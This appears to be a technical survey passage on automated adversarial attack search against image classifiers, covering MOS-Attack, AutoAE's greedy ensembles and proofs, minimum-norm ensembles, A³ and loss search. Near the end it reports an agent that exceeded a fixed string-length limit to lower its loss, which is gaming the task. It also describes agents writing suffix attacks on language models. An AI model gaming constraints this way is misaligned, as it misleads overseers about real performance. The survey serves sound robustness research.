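$$\max_{\delta_1, \ldots, \delta_K} \ \min_i \ \max_k \ f_i(\delta_k)$$

Suppose one perturbation gives values of 3 and 1 on two losses, and another gives 1 and 2. The best values are 3 for the first loss and 2 for the second. The score is the lower of these, 2, so the attack should try to increase the second loss. One perturbation can therefore raise some of the losses while another raises the rest.

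The minimum and maximum have kinks that make gradient steps oscillate, so Guo and colleagues replace them with smooth approximations. The objective becomes

$$-\mu \log \sum_i \left( \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_i(\delta_k)/\mu} \right)^{-1}$$

where a smaller $\mu$ gives a closer approximation. They maximise this with Croce and Hein's version of PGD and project each perturbation back into the l-infinity limit separately. There is no population and no mutation.

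Guo and colleagues call the method parameter-free because it gives every loss the same weight. But the losses have different scales, and the formula doesn't adjust for them. While the model still classifies an image correctly, the margin loss and DLR are at most zero and cross-entropy is above zero. Cross-entropy would then never be the exact minimum, so it would have no influence until the attack had succeeded. Smoothing gives cross-entropy some influence, but how much depends on $\mu$.

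The experiments compare MOS-Attack with an ensemble of eight PGD attacks, one for each loss. Every attack runs for 50 steps, so the ensemble takes 400 gradient evaluations per image, while MOS-Attack with five perturbations takes about 250. MOS-Attack was stronger on 10 of 17 networks and the ensemble on the other seven. The average difference in strength was practically zero, so the advantage of MOS-Attack here is that it needs about three eighths less computation.

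Guo and colleagues also tested smaller sets of losses on four of the networks. The table shows robust accuracy, converted from their success rates, which appear to count every misclassified picture.

| Attack | Gradient evaluations | CIFAR-10 network 1 | CIFAR-10 network 2 | CIFAR-10 network 3 | ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 50 | 68.57% | 68.11% | 69.55% | 40.98% |
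| Cross-entropy, margin and DLR, one perturbation | 50 | 68.81% | 68.37% | 69.77% | 41.18% |
| Three of the searched losses, one perturbation | 50 | 66.49% | 66.09% | 66.97% | 39.14% |
| All eight losses, five perturbations | 250 | 66.49% | 66.08% | 66.90% | 38.86% |
| Ensemble of eight attacks | 400 | 66.50% | 66.06% | 66.94% | 38.74% |

Combining the three standard losses made the attack slightly weaker than cross-entropy alone on all four networks. Combining three of the searched losses took the same amount of computation and was nearly as strong as the full ensemble. Most of the improvement over cross-entropy therefore seems to come from better losses. Guo and colleagues report that one of the four searched losses was the best single loss on every network, but they don't give its success rate separately, so it's unclear how much combining three of them adds.

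Guo and colleagues' analysis of the finished perturbations supports the same conclusion. They count a perturbation as effective for a loss if its rescaled loss value is more than 75% of the highest in its set. By this measure, 61.3% of the adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on ImageNet were effective for all eight losses. They conclude that the losses conflict little, which leaves a multi-objective method with few trade-offs to exploit.

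## Greedy construction of attack ensembles

A greedy algorithm builds a solution by repeatedly adding the piece that helps most at that point, and it never removes one. AutoAE, by Liu and colleagues, builds attack ensembles this way. The attacks in an ensemble run separately, so each breaks the same images regardless of which other attacks are present. This makes the search simpler than CAA's genetic search for a sequence and allows a proof that the result is not far from the best possible.

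### The greedy rule

The tester supplies a model, a set of images the model classifies correctly, a pool of attacks, and a limit on the total number of steps. A candidate is an attack paired with a number of steps, so A(10) means attack A run for ten steps. The success rate $Q(E)$ of an ensemble $E$ is the share of images that at least one member of $E$ makes the model misclassify.

AutoAE starts with an empty ensemble. In each round it works out, for every candidate $A(t)$, how much the success rate would rise per step spent:

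$$\frac{Q(E \oplus A(t)) - Q(E)}{t}$$

Here $\oplus$ means adding the candidate to the ensemble. AutoAE adds the candidate with the highest value, and in a tie it takes the one with fewer steps. It stops when the best candidate would break no new images or would take the total over the limit.

AutoAE then shrinks the ensemble by dropping the shorter run if the same attack appears twice, on the assumption that the longer run breaks every image the shorter one does. This assumption is usually safe, but Croce and Hein's version of PGD sets its step sizes according to the length of the run, so its 20-step run is not simply its 10-step run with ten more steps.

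The tester can compare candidates without running any ensembles, by running each attack once in advance and recording which images it breaks and after how many steps. The success rate of any ensemble then follows from these records. The released code, *AutoAE* by LeegerPENG, stores them in one file for each attack and norm. Liu and colleagues also allow only eight step counts per attack, which leaves 40 candidates for the five l-infinity attacks in their pool. Allowing every step count up to 1,000 would give 5,000.

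CAA can't use this shortcut. In a chain, attack B's result depends on the image it receives from attack A, so the results of running A and B separately don't show how the chain would perform.

### A worked example

Suppose the pool has three attacks and the tester has ten images. The table lists the images each candidate breaks and how many new images it would add per step in each round.

| Candidate | Images it breaks | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
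|---|---|---|---|---|
| A(10) | 1–5 | **5/10 = 0.50** | chosen | chosen |
| A(20) | 1–6 | 6/20 = 0.30 | 1/20 = 0.05 | 0 |
| B(10) | 5–7 | 3/10 = 0.30 | **2/10 = 0.20** | chosen |
| C(20) | 1–4, 7, 8 | 6/20 = 0.30 | 2/20 = 0.10 | **1/20 = 0.05** |

AutoAE picks A(10), then B(10), then C(20). In the fourth round no candidate breaks a new image, so it stops. The ensemble breaks eight images, while the best single attacks, A(20) and C(20), break six each. But the ensemble takes 40 steps, twice as many as either.

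The greedy ensemble uses more steps than necessary. B(10) and C(20) break the same eight images in 30 steps, so A(10) is unnecessary. The shrinking rule doesn't remove it, because the rule only applies to two runs of the same attack. If A(20) also broke image 9, AutoAE would add it and then drop A(10). With a limit of 30 steps, AutoAE would stop after A(10) and B(10) with seven images broken, one fewer than B(10) and C(20) would break together. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can get stuck like this and suggest letting it delete or exchange members.

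### How far from the best ensemble can it be?

The proof rests on two properties, which Grammel, Hellerstein and colleagues (2016), in *Scenario Submodular Cover*, define as follows for a function $f$ of a set. The function is monotone if $f(S) \le f(S')$ whenever $S'$ contains everything in $S$. It is submodular if, for any item $i$ outside $S'$, it also satisfies

$$f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \ \ge\ f(S' \cup \{i\}) - f(S')$$

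In other words, an item adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set that contains the small one. In the example, C(20) adds six images to the empty ensemble, two when the ensemble already contains A(10), and one when it contains both A(10) and B(10).

An ensemble's success rate is monotone and submodular. On a single image, the ensemble scores 1 if any member breaks the image and 0 otherwise, so adding an attack never lowers the score. A new attack raises the score only if it breaks the image and no current member does. If that holds for a large ensemble, it also holds for any subset of it, so the gain from adding an attack can't grow as the ensemble does. The success rate is the average of these scores over all the images, and averaging preserves both properties.

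Liu and colleagues' first theorem says that if AutoAE returns an ensemble $E$ that takes $T$ steps in total, then

$$Q(E) \ge \left(1 - \frac{1}{e}\right) \max_{E'} Q(E'(T))$$

where $E'(T)$ is any other ensemble cut off after $T$ steps. The factor is about 0.632. So if the best ensemble with that many steps breaks 50% of the images, AutoAE's breaks at least 31.6%.

The proof compares AutoAE's ensemble with the best one, whose success rate is $Q^*$. Let $Q_j$ be AutoAE's success rate before round $j$.

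1. Adding the whole of the best ensemble to AutoAE's would bring the success rate to at least $Q^*$, because success is monotone.
2. That would take at most $T$ steps, so the average gain per step would be at least $(Q^* - Q_j)/T$.
3. Because of submodularity, at least one member of the best ensemble would gain that much per step if it were added on its own.
4. AutoAE picks the candidate with the highest gain per step, so it does at least as well. A round of $t_j$ steps therefore closes at least a fraction $t_j/T$ of the remaining gap.

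The gap starts at $Q^*$, and each round multiplies it by at most $1 - t_j/T$, which is never more than $e^{-t_j/T}$. Since the $t_j$ add up to $T$, the final gap is at most $Q^*/e$.

The theorem is weaker than it looks because $T$ is the number of steps AutoAE used, which may be far below the tester's limit. Suppose the limit is 1,000 steps, one attack breaks 1 of 100 images in one step, and another breaks 90 in 1,000 steps. The first attack breaks more images per step, so AutoAE adds it. Adding the second would bring the total to 1,001 steps, so AutoAE stops with one broken image. The theorem still holds, since no ensemble does better in one step. A sensible tester would also check the best single attack that fits within the limit.

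Finding the best ensemble is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Choosing a fixed number of equally long attacks to break as many images as possible is the maximum coverage problem, a standard NP-hard problem. Liu and colleagues also conclude that finding the best ensemble is NP-hard, but their argument doesn't prove it. They show only that choosing an ensemble is a special case of a problem known to be hard, and special cases of hard problems can be easy.

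The second theorem concerns how quickly the ensemble breaks images. It uses the expected number of steps,

$$C(E) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \left(1 - Q(E(t))\right)$$

which is the average number of steps before an image breaks. With no limit on the total number of steps, AutoAE's value of $C$ is at most four times the lowest that any ensemble from the pool can achieve.

This measure can favour a longer ensemble. In the worked example, suppose each attack breaks its images only at the end of its run. AutoAE's ensemble then breaks five images after 10 steps, two after 20 and one after 40, an average of 16.25 steps per image. Running B(10) and C(20) averages 22.5 steps in either order, although the pair needs fewer steps in total. The difference matters to testers who stop attacking an image as soon as it breaks.

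No attack in the pool breaks images 9 and 10, though, so the sum in the formula never stops growing and $C$ is infinite for every ensemble. The same would happen with any robust model. The theorem is therefore informative only for the images that the pool can break. Leaving out the others doesn't change AutoAE's choices, since they never add to any candidate's gain.

Liu and colleagues omit the proof of the factor of four and refer to earlier work on scheduling. In *An Online Algorithm for Maximizing Submodular Functions*, Streeter and Golovin consider jobs that someone can complete by spending time on activities. Here the jobs are images, the activities are attacks and time is the number of steps. *A Local Search Algorithm for the Min-Sum Submodular Cover Problem* (2022) credits them with the first proof of the factor but points out that their general definition is flawed because, if activities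 can take arbitrarily little time, there may be no activity with the highest gain per unit of time. AutoAE avoids this problem because every attack takes at least one step. According to *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010), the argument goes back to work by Feige and colleagues in 2004.

Both theorems apply only to the model, images and pool that the tester used to build the ensemble. They also compare AutoAE only with other ensembles from the same pool, so if no attack in the pool works well against a defense that masks its gradients, even the best ensemble may be nearly useless.

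### Why the proof fails for sequences

If only the chain of attack A followed by attack B breaks an image, adding B to an empty sequence gains nothing, but adding it after A breaks the image. This increase in B's marginal gain violates submodularity.

The greedy rule can do very badly in such a case. Suppose A and B each break none of 100 images alone, running A and then B breaks 90, and a third operation C breaks one image whether or not it is part of a chain. The rule adds C first. Neither A nor B would then add anything, so it stops with one image broken. Changing the numbers can make the shortfall as large as you like, so no constant factor like 0.632 holds for every pool of operations. Greedy search may still find good sequences in practice, including when it also chooses the loss, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

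The tester could restore the guarantee by putting whole chains in the pool. "A then B" would be one candidate, with the steps of both attacks. AutoAE would run it separately from the others, so the ensemble's success would be submodular again. But there are millions of possible chains, so even the first round would be impractical without another search method to pick out promising ones.

### The test on 45 defenses

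Liu and colleagues built one ensemble for each norm, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and an adversarially trained network. They chose older networks, ranked 49th on the RobustBench leaderboard for l-infinity and 14th on the one for l2, to see whether the ensembles would work on stronger defenses. They set a total limit of 1,000 steps.

| Norm | Members of the ensemble | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
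| l-infinity | PGD with cross-entropy (32), FAB (63), PGD with DLR (160), MultiTargeted (378) | 633 |
| l2 | PGD with cross-entropy (32), DDN (625), PGD with DLR (32), MultiTargeted (63) | 752 |

Both PGD attacks use Croce and Hein's version. AutoAE ran for seven rounds on l-infinity and then shrank the ensemble to four members. For l2, the paper gives the final ensemble size as three but lists four members, and its step count for DDN is not one of the eight values the appendix allows.

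The totals may also understate the computation required. Liu and colleagues treat a step as one gradient evaluation, but their MultiTargeted code comes from CAA, and Mao and colleagues count nine gradient evaluations per step for that attack. On that count, the l-infinity ensemble takes at least 3,657 gradient evaluations per image. AutoAE would then have counted only a ninth of MultiTargeted's computation when it compared gains per step, which could explain why MultiTargeted makes up more than half of the l-infinity ensemble.

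They then ran the two ensembles, unchanged, on 45 leading defenses from the RobustBench leaderboards of January 2022. The table shows how much lower robust accuracy was under the ensembles than under AutoAttack.

| Test | Defenses | Lower than AutoAttack | Average difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 20 | 20 | 0.08 points | 0.46 points |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 15 | 4 | 0.23 points | 3.28 points |
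| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 5 | 5 | 0.04 points | 0.07 points |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 5 | 5 | 0.58 points | 1.44 points |

AutoAE was never weaker than AutoAttack. It was also at least as strong as CAA on 12 of the 13 defenses with published CAA results, even though CAA searched for a separate policy for each defense. The exception was a CIFAR-10 defense by Gowal and colleagues, where robust accuracy was 62.77% under CAA and 62.79% under AutoAE, a difference of two images in 10,000.

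AutoAE gave the lowest robust accuracy yet recorded on 29 defenses, but most of the improvements were tiny. The median improvement on the previous record was 0.04 percentage points, or four images in 10,000, and only seven of the 29 were larger than 0.1 points. Five of those seven were on ImageNet, where the test used 5,000 images, so the 1.44-point difference amounts to 72 more broken images.

The average l2 difference comes almost entirely from one defense, by Rice and colleagues, where robust accuracy fell from 67.68% to 64.40%. Across the other 14 defenses, the average difference was 0.01 points. An outlier this large needs an independent check before it is given much weight.

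Liu and colleagues report an even less believable result for the top CIFAR-10 defense, by Rebuffi and colleagues. An ensemble built specifically for this defense reduces its robust accuracy to 46.3%, compared with 66.53% under their general ensemble. The new ensemble uses MultiTargeted, PGD with cross-entropy, Carlini and Wagner's attack and FAB. Of these, the general ensemble lacks only Carlini and Wagner's attack, whose margin loss is close to MultiTargeted's. It would be remarkable if this attack found adversarial examples for another 20% of the test set that the others all missed. A mistake in the code that let the attack exceed the norm limit could produce such a drop, and I would treat the figure as an error until someone reproduces it.

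In a further experiment, they created adversarial examples on one defense and tried them on another. Across six pairs of CIFAR-10 defenses, AutoAE's images lowered the second network's accuracy by an average of 1.2 points more than AutoAttack's and 3.5 points more than CAA's. These margins are larger than in the main test, though AutoAE wasn't designed for this task.

### Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

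AutoAE records whether an attack succeeded on an image within one perturbation limit, such as 8/255. The results and the best ensemble might differ at another limit. Scionis and colleagues avoid choosing a limit by using minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify an image. DDN and FAB are attacks of this kind.

A single run of a minimum-norm attack measures robust accuracy at every limit. If the attack breaks four images with changes of 2, 5, 6 and 10 levels, the model's measured robust accuracy on them is 75% at a limit of four levels, 25% at eight and zero at ten. Like any measured robust accuracy, the curve through these values is an upper bound on the true one.

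The group measures an ensemble by how close its curve comes to the best one that the whole pool can produce. They take the smallest change that any attack in the pool found for each image and call the resulting curve the attack frontier. Their score, the Attack Optimality Index, comes from an earlier benchmark called AttackBench:

$$\mathrm{AOI}(a) = \frac{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_{\min} - \mathrm{area}(a)}{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_{\min} - \mathrm{area}(\text{frontier})}$$

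Here $\rho(0)$ is the accuracy on clean images and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is the limit at which the frontier reaches zero. Both areas lie under the curves from zero to $\epsilon_{\min}$. Suppose the smallest changes that the pool found for the four images were 2, 4, 6 and 8 levels. Then $\epsilon_{\min}$ is 8 and the area under the frontier is the average change, 5. Because the curve stops at 8, the attack's area is the average of 2, 5, 6 and 8, which is 5.25. Its index is (8 − 5.25)/(8 − 5), or about 92%.

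An index of 100% means that the ensemble matches everything in the pool, but an attack outside the pool might still find smaller changes.

The pool has seven minimum-norm algorithms, which together cover the l0, l1, l2 and l-infinity norms. The l0 norm counts the changed values, and the l1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes. One algorithm is a new version of Croce and Hein's PGD that tightens the limit on the size of the change whenever it fools the model and loosens the limit whenever it doesn't. The group runs each algorithm in its ordinary form and also aims it at each of the nine most likely wrong classes. Algorithms that can use random starting points get five more runs.

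The greedy rule resembles AutoAE's, but when it extends an attack already in the ensemble, it counts only the extra computation. In the worked example above, going from A(10) to A(20) would count as ten steps, whereas AutoAE counts all 20 and removes the shorter run afterwards. The rule adds whichever extension raises the average index most per query. A query is one forward or one backward pass, so a gradient evaluation counts as two.

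Scionis and colleagues call their algorithm a heuristic and prove no bound, but their index is submodular too. For each image, an attack contributes the amount by which its smallest change falls below $\epsilon_{\min}$, and the ensemble takes the largest contribution from any member. A new attack adds only the amount by which it beats the current best, and that amount can't grow as the ensemble does. AutoAE's proof doesn't apply directly because their algorithm has extra rules, such as allowing a random restart only if the ordinary run is already in the ensemble.

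They built the ensembles on 17 models, 12 for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images for each model and norm. They stopped the greedy search at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble contains the smaller ones, so a tester can start with the smallest and extend it later. The ensembles transferred well to the new models, where the average index was within 0.4 points of the average on the original 17.

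The table compares them with AutoAttack on the 13 new models. The last two columns give the number of models on which the 12,000-query ensemble was at least as strong.

| Norm | AutoAttack, average index | 4,000 queries | 12,000 queries | By the index | At the customary limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 97.83% | 97.83% | 98.94% | 13 | 10 |
| l2 | 97.14% | 98.83% | 99.56% | 12 | 13 |
| l-infinity | 99.23% | 99.29% | 99.57% | 10 | 5 |

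AutoAttack has no l0 version, and its index in the other norms is approximate. It reports robust accuracy at a single perturbation limit, so the group ran it at ten limits for each model and joined the points with straight lines. Where the true curve dips below a line, the line overstates robust accuracy and makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. This could matter on l-infinity, where the average indices differ by about a third of a point.

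Most of the ensembles' 1.5-point average advantage at the usual l2 limit comes from ImageNet. One model there fell from 20.3% to 15.5%, while the average difference on the eight CIFAR-10 models was 0.7 points. But none of the 13 models was trained specifically to withstand l2 attacks. Four of the 17 training models were, and on those the 12,000-query ensemble tied AutoAttack on three and was 0.1 points weaker on the fourth. This agrees with AutoAE's l2 results, where 11 of 15 defenses showed no change. AutoAttack seems to leave room for improvement mainly on models attacked under a norm they weren't trained for.

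On l-infinity, the 12,000-query ensemble uses 8,700 queries for random restarts and only 100 for targeted runs, which aim at a particular wrong class. CAA and AutoAE both use most of their l-infinity computation on MultiTargeted, and AutoAttack also includes a targeted attack. Having so few targeted runs may be why the ensemble remained slightly weaker than AutoAttack at the usual l-infinity limit. Scionis and colleagues give another reason, that their search optimised the whole curve while AutoAttack concentrates on one point.

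The query counts are hard to compare because AutoAttack stops attacking an image once the model misclassifies it, while the ensembles use their full budget on every image to look for smaller perturbations. AutoAttack averaged between 192 and 7,006 queries per image on the new models, depending on the model and norm. On the ImageNet model that fell to 15.5%, it used 2,204 queries per image and the ensemble used 12,000. The ensemble with the smallest budget reached 16.8% with 4,000. But AutoAttack would have to run again for each additional perturbation limit, while the ensemble's results cover all of them.

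These budgets also leave out the queries used to build the ensembles. For l-infinity, the pool has four attacks: two algorithms, plus the new version of PGD with each of two losses. Each attack gets one ordinary run, nine targeted runs and five restarts, which makes 60 runs of up to 1,000 queries. Running them all on 1,000 images for each of 17 models would take about a billion queries. Other testers can reuse the finished ensembles, and adding a new attack to the pool requires running only that attack.

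The whole curve is useful because the ranking of defenses can depend on the limit. When the group varied the l2 limit on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defenses moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. The group also suggests rejecting a new defense early if its curve after 4,000 queries is below an established defense's curve after 12,000, because more queries from the same ensemble can only lower the new defense's curve. But the established defense's curve is also an upper bound, so a different attack could still lower it and reverse the order.

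Every attack in the pool relies on gradients, so the ensembles can't reliably test defenses that mask gradients. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't need gradients, for such cases. Scionis and colleagues say that testers could add black-box attacks and perturbations such as adversarial patches to the pool if they find a common way to measure the computation these require.

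## Searching over losses and network changes as well as attacks

CAA and AutoAE choose among ready-made attacks and run them on the unmodified defended network. People who break defenses by hand can also write a new loss or work on a simplified copy of the network. Researchers call an attack tailored to one defense an adaptive attack. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive attacks with nine different losses to break 13 published defenses. The designers of all 13 had already tried adaptive attacks, but those were too weak.

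*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) introduces a tool called Adaptive AutoAttack (A³). For each new defense, the tool searches over the usual attacks, losses and changes to the network, and picks which to use. It works within the same norm limit as AutoAttack, so any advantage comes from better search.

### What the search can change

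A³ chooses from eight attacks, including FGSM, PGD, Croce and Hein's version of PGD, FAB and Square Attack. It also chooses their settings, such as how many steps PGD takes (20 to 200). If the defense has random components, A³ can average the gradient over several random draws to reduce the effect of noise in any one draw.

The search can combine most of these attacks with any of five losses: cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR, one that only lowers the true class's score, and one that pushes the logits toward those of a picture from another class. A loss can target one specific wrong class or any wrong class, and most can be computed from either logits or probabilities. Yao and colleagues leave in combinations that make little sense and rely on the search to discard them.

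Changes to the network deal with parts that block gradients. Suppose the defended network is $f(x) = h(g(x))$, where $g$ is JPEG compression of the input. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_x L = J_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_z L(h(z)) \quad \text{at } z = g(x)$$

JPEG compression rounds numbers, so its derivative $J_g$ and the gradient are zero almost everywhere. One remedy, from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, is to compute the output with the real $g$ but use the derivative of a smooth stand-in. A³ offers three stand-ins: the identity function, a single convolution, and a small two-layer network. It trains the last two to approximate $g$.

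The choice of stand-in can greatly change the measured robust accuracy. One defense re-encodes the pixel values before they reach the network. Under the same 50-step attack, its robust accuracy was 18.5% with the identity as the stand-in, 8.9% with the convolution and 3.7% with the two-layer network.

The other remedy is to delete $g$ from the copy, which is possible if $g$'s output has the same shape as its input. Either way, A³ uses the altered copy only to produce candidate pictures, and it counts a picture as a success only if the picture fools the original defense.

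### The search step by step

1. **Network change.** A³ runs one default attack, Croce and Hein's PGD with cross-entropy, on each altered version of the network. It keeps the version that works best against the real defense.
2. **Proposals.** It draws 100 images and tries 64 candidate attacks on them, using a form of Bayesian optimisation called the Tree of Parzen Estimators to propose the attacks and their settings.
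3. **Elimination.** The best 16 candidates go on to 200 images, and the best four of those to 400. The winner joins the ensemble.
4. **Repetition.** A³ sets aside the images that the ensemble already breaks and repeats steps 2 and 3 on the rest, until it has three attacks.

With elimination, one round takes 6,400 + 3,200 + 1,600 = 11,200 single-image attack runs, while testing all 64 candidates on the 10,000 test images would take 640,000.

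A candidate's score is the share of images it breaks, with a small term based on cross-entropy to settle ties. A candidate that exceeds a time limit, between 0.5 and 3 seconds per image depending on the network, scores minus infinity. On one network, a 0.5-second limit ruled out NES, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from many outputs, and versions of FGSM with too many repeats. Below the limit, speed does not affect the score, whereas AutoAE ranks attacks by the images they break per step.

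In step 1, A³ chooses the network change using a single loss before it tries any others, so it could miss a change that helps only with a different loss.

The result is an attack ensemble, although Yao and colleagues call it a sequence. Each attack starts from the original picture, and A³ returns the first success, so the order of the attacks affects only the running time.

### Results on 24 defenses

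Yao and colleagues tested A³ on 24 CIFAR-10 models. On ten of them, it found at least three percentage points more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. The first four rows of the table use an l-infinity limit of 4/255. The rest use 8/255, except for confidence-calibrated training, which uses 0.03. All times are in minutes on one graphics card.

| Defense | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, A³ | Run time, AutoAttack | Run time, A³ | Search time |
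|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metzen's detector | 6.17% | 3.04% | 21 | 13 | 80 |
| Input transformations | 22.30% | 12.14% | 19 | 17 | 99 |
| k-winners-take-all | 19.82% | 11.11% | 49 | 22 | 189 |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 64.91% | 17.70% | 157 | 2,280 | 1,548 |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 5.40% | 2.31% | 95 | 146 | 828 |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 77.64% | 26.87% | 101 | 205 | 659 |
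| JEM with JPEG and reverse sigmoid | 15.27% | 5.24% | 261 | 79 | 746 |
| Adversarially trained network with random rotation | 49.53% | 41.99% | 255 | 462 | 900 |
| JEM with random rotation | 22.29% | 13.45% | 114 | 374 | 1,023 |
| Hu's detector | 6.25% | 3.07% | 110 | 56 | 502 |

A detector rejects suspicious inputs, so an adversarial example must fool the classifier and get past the detector. K-winners-take-all keeps only the largest activations in a layer, which makes the gradients erratic. JEM is a classifier also trained to model what images look like. Yao and colleagues built three of the ten defenses by adding JPEG compression and a reverse sigmoid, or random rotation, to existing networks.

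The two largest gains needed extra computation. With the usual limit of one second per image, A³ beat AutoAttack by only 1.35 points on the first adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network. The 47-point gain came after Yao and colleagues raised the limit to 30 seconds. The search then selected a single NES attack, which ran for 38 hours, while AutoAttack ran for two and a half. AutoAttack might also have found more adversarial examples with that much time.

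Against confidence-calibrated training, the usual three attacks lowered robust accuracy to 39.54%, and an ensemble of eight lowered it to 26.87%. The defense's designers had reached 31.6% with their own adaptive attack and some black-box attacks. On many other models, though, one strong attack caused nearly all of the drop in robust accuracy. Some ensembles even end with FGSM or another weak attack, because no candidate broke any more images and the tie-breaker determined the choice.

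On the other 14 models, A³'s robust accuracy was between 0.68 points lower and 0.37 points higher than AutoAttack's, and its attacks usually ran faster, not counting the search. With the search included, A³ took longer than AutoAttack on every model.

The search seems fairly robust. On eight of the models, adding eight useless attacks and four dummy losses raised the average robust accuracy only from 9.96% to 10.30%, and increasing the proposals per round from 64 to 96 brought it back to 9.97%. In another test, the Tree of Parzen Estimators beat random proposals by 1.3 points on average, and Yao and colleagues say random search can be competitive.

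### A case where the network change mattered

JEM is the clearest example, because Yao and colleagues attacked it with and without the extra layers. Without them, AutoAttack lowered JEM's accuracy to 5.15% and A³ lowered it to 5.16%. They then added JPEG compression to the input and a reverse sigmoid, a layer that distorts the gradient, to the output. JEM's accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 15.27%, even though they had given AutoAttack a stand-in for the JPEG step. A³ removed both layers from its copy of the model and lowered accuracy to 5.24%, almost the same as without the layers.

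Yao and colleagues credit most of this ten-point gain to deleting the reverse sigmoid. A 50-step PGD attack that replaced only the derivative of the JPEG step left accuracy at 84% or more with any of the three replacements, apparently because the reverse sigmoid was still in place.

A³ used standard attacks: Croce and Hein's PGD with the margin loss, the same PGD with the DLR loss, and then FGSM. The order can't explain the gain either, since each attack starts from the original image.

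In other cases the loss mattered more. Against Hu's detector, A³ chose PGD with the loss that only lowers the true class's score. This attack is fairly weak, but it doesn't make the network overconfident in a wrong class, so the detector misses its images. A hand-made attack by Tramèr and colleagues did better, lowering robust accuracy to zero.

### Searching for new losses

A³ chooses among known losses, while *Tightening the Approximation Error of Adversarial Risk with Auto Loss Function Search* (Xia, Li and Li, 2021) searches for new ones. Each loss is a tree of operations, such as addition, maximum and softmax, applied to the logits and the true label. A genetic algorithm evolves 100 trees over 50 generations, scoring each tree by how many of 1,000 images a ten-step PGD attack breaks using that loss.

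On ten adversarially trained networks, the best new loss lowered robust accuracy by 0.2 to 1.6 points more than the best hand-made one. A single search can fail, since only 65 of 90 searches on six of the networks found a loss that beat the hand-made ones. Xia and colleagues then simplified five of the formulas and tested them on seven other networks, where the best of the five beat the hand-made losses by 0.8 to 2.4 points. Guo and colleagues use four of these five as the searched losses in MOS-Attack.

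One of the formulas, with $z$ for the logits, is

$$\exp\left(-\max\left(\mathrm{softmax}\left(z + 2\,\mathrm{softmax}(5z)\right)\right)\right)$$

This loss doesn't contain the true label. Raising it lowers the model's confidence in its top class, whichever class that is. While the model classifies the image correctly, this pushes the image towards the decision boundary. Once the image has crossed, raising the loss further could push it back, so the attack needs to save any misclassified image it finds.

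Xia and colleagues suggest that the new losses work better because they follow the model's actual errors more closely and are easier for PGD to maximize. They base this on plots of the loss around a few images, which is fairly thin evidence.

### Do sequences alone gain only 1%?

Yao and colleagues argue that a search over sequences covers too little. They say that CAA was tested on adversarially trained models and improved on AutoAttack by up to 1%, while A³ found 3% to 50% more adversarial examples on ten models. The 1% figure is correct for CIFAR-10, but CAA's lead over AutoAttack reached 2.3 points on ImageNet.

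But the two studies mostly attacked different kinds of defense. A³ gained very little on adversarially trained networks too. On five leading networks of this kind from RobustBench, its largest gain over AutoAttack was 0.08 points, less than its variation between runs. Three runs on one of these networks gave 59.22%, 59.32% and 59.56%.

Both studies include an adversarially trained network by Carmon and colleagues, and AutoAttack gave the same figure for it in each. Xia and colleagues also tested this network.

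| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy, 100 steps | 61.87% |
| PGD with the margin loss, 100 steps | 60.60% |
| PGD with the best searched loss, 100 steps | 59.80% |
| AutoAttack | 59.53% |
| A³ | 59.51% |
| CAA, searched on this network | 59.38% |

Here the sequence search did slightly better than A³, by 13 images in 10,000. Changing the loss in a single PGD attack made a much larger difference. Both studies also tested JEM, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 8.15% in Mao and colleagues' test and 5.15% in Yao and colleagues', so the set-ups must have differed.

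Further searching may find few additional adversarial examples on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Guo and colleagues ran PGD on 12 such networks, using eight losses with five restarts each. Together, the 40 runs on each network broke at most 0.34 percentage points more images than MOS-Attack did with eight perturbations.

A³'s large gains show that breaking unusual defenses takes unusual attacks. They leave open how well sequences would work, because neither study ran a sequence search on the defenses where A³ did best. CAA would probably struggle against the reverse sigmoid, since five of its six l-infinity attacks need useful gradients and chaining the attacks wouldn't restore them. But chaining might still help once A³ has made the gradients usable. A fair test would compare A³ with and without the option of starting one attack from another's output, at equal running time.

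### Letting language models write the attacks

Later work searches over similar components without testing sequences. *HO-FMN* (2024) searches over the loss, optimiser and step-size schedule of a single minimum-norm attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) has language models write attacks on published image defenses, given the paper and the code, instead of searching a fixed space. It counts a defense as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy. Three models, each allowed to run its code and fix it up to 30 times, together broke three defenses. According to *Claudini* (2026), the best agents in that benchmark succeeded on 21% of the real-world defenses.

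*Claudini* has agents write algorithms that attack language models by searching for a short string that, when added to a prompt, makes the model produce a chosen output. The agents start with more than 30 published methods and their scores, then write and test new ones under a fixed compute limit. The best new method reached about a tenth of the loss that a conventional tuning program reached with 25 of the published methods. The agents made most of their progress by combining parts of known methods and tuning the result.

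One agent came close to building a sequence by combining several methods in one program and switching some of them on only after the loss fell below a threshold. Its best algorithm was weaker than those of two other agents, but *Claudini* does not test the switching separately, so something else could explain the weaker result.

Another agent stopped finding improvements and began making the string longer than the fixed limit, which enlarges the perturbation set. Its training loss fell sharply, but the gain didn't carry over to the held-out test.

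## Chaining changes of colour, brightness and angle with pixel noise

Most of the attacks described so far stay within a norm limit, such as 8/255 for every colour value. But a picture can change far more than that and still show the same thing. Tilting a photograph of a truck by five degrees, or recolouring the truck green, changes many pixel values by dozens of levels, and people still see a truck. Researchers call such changes semantic perturbations.

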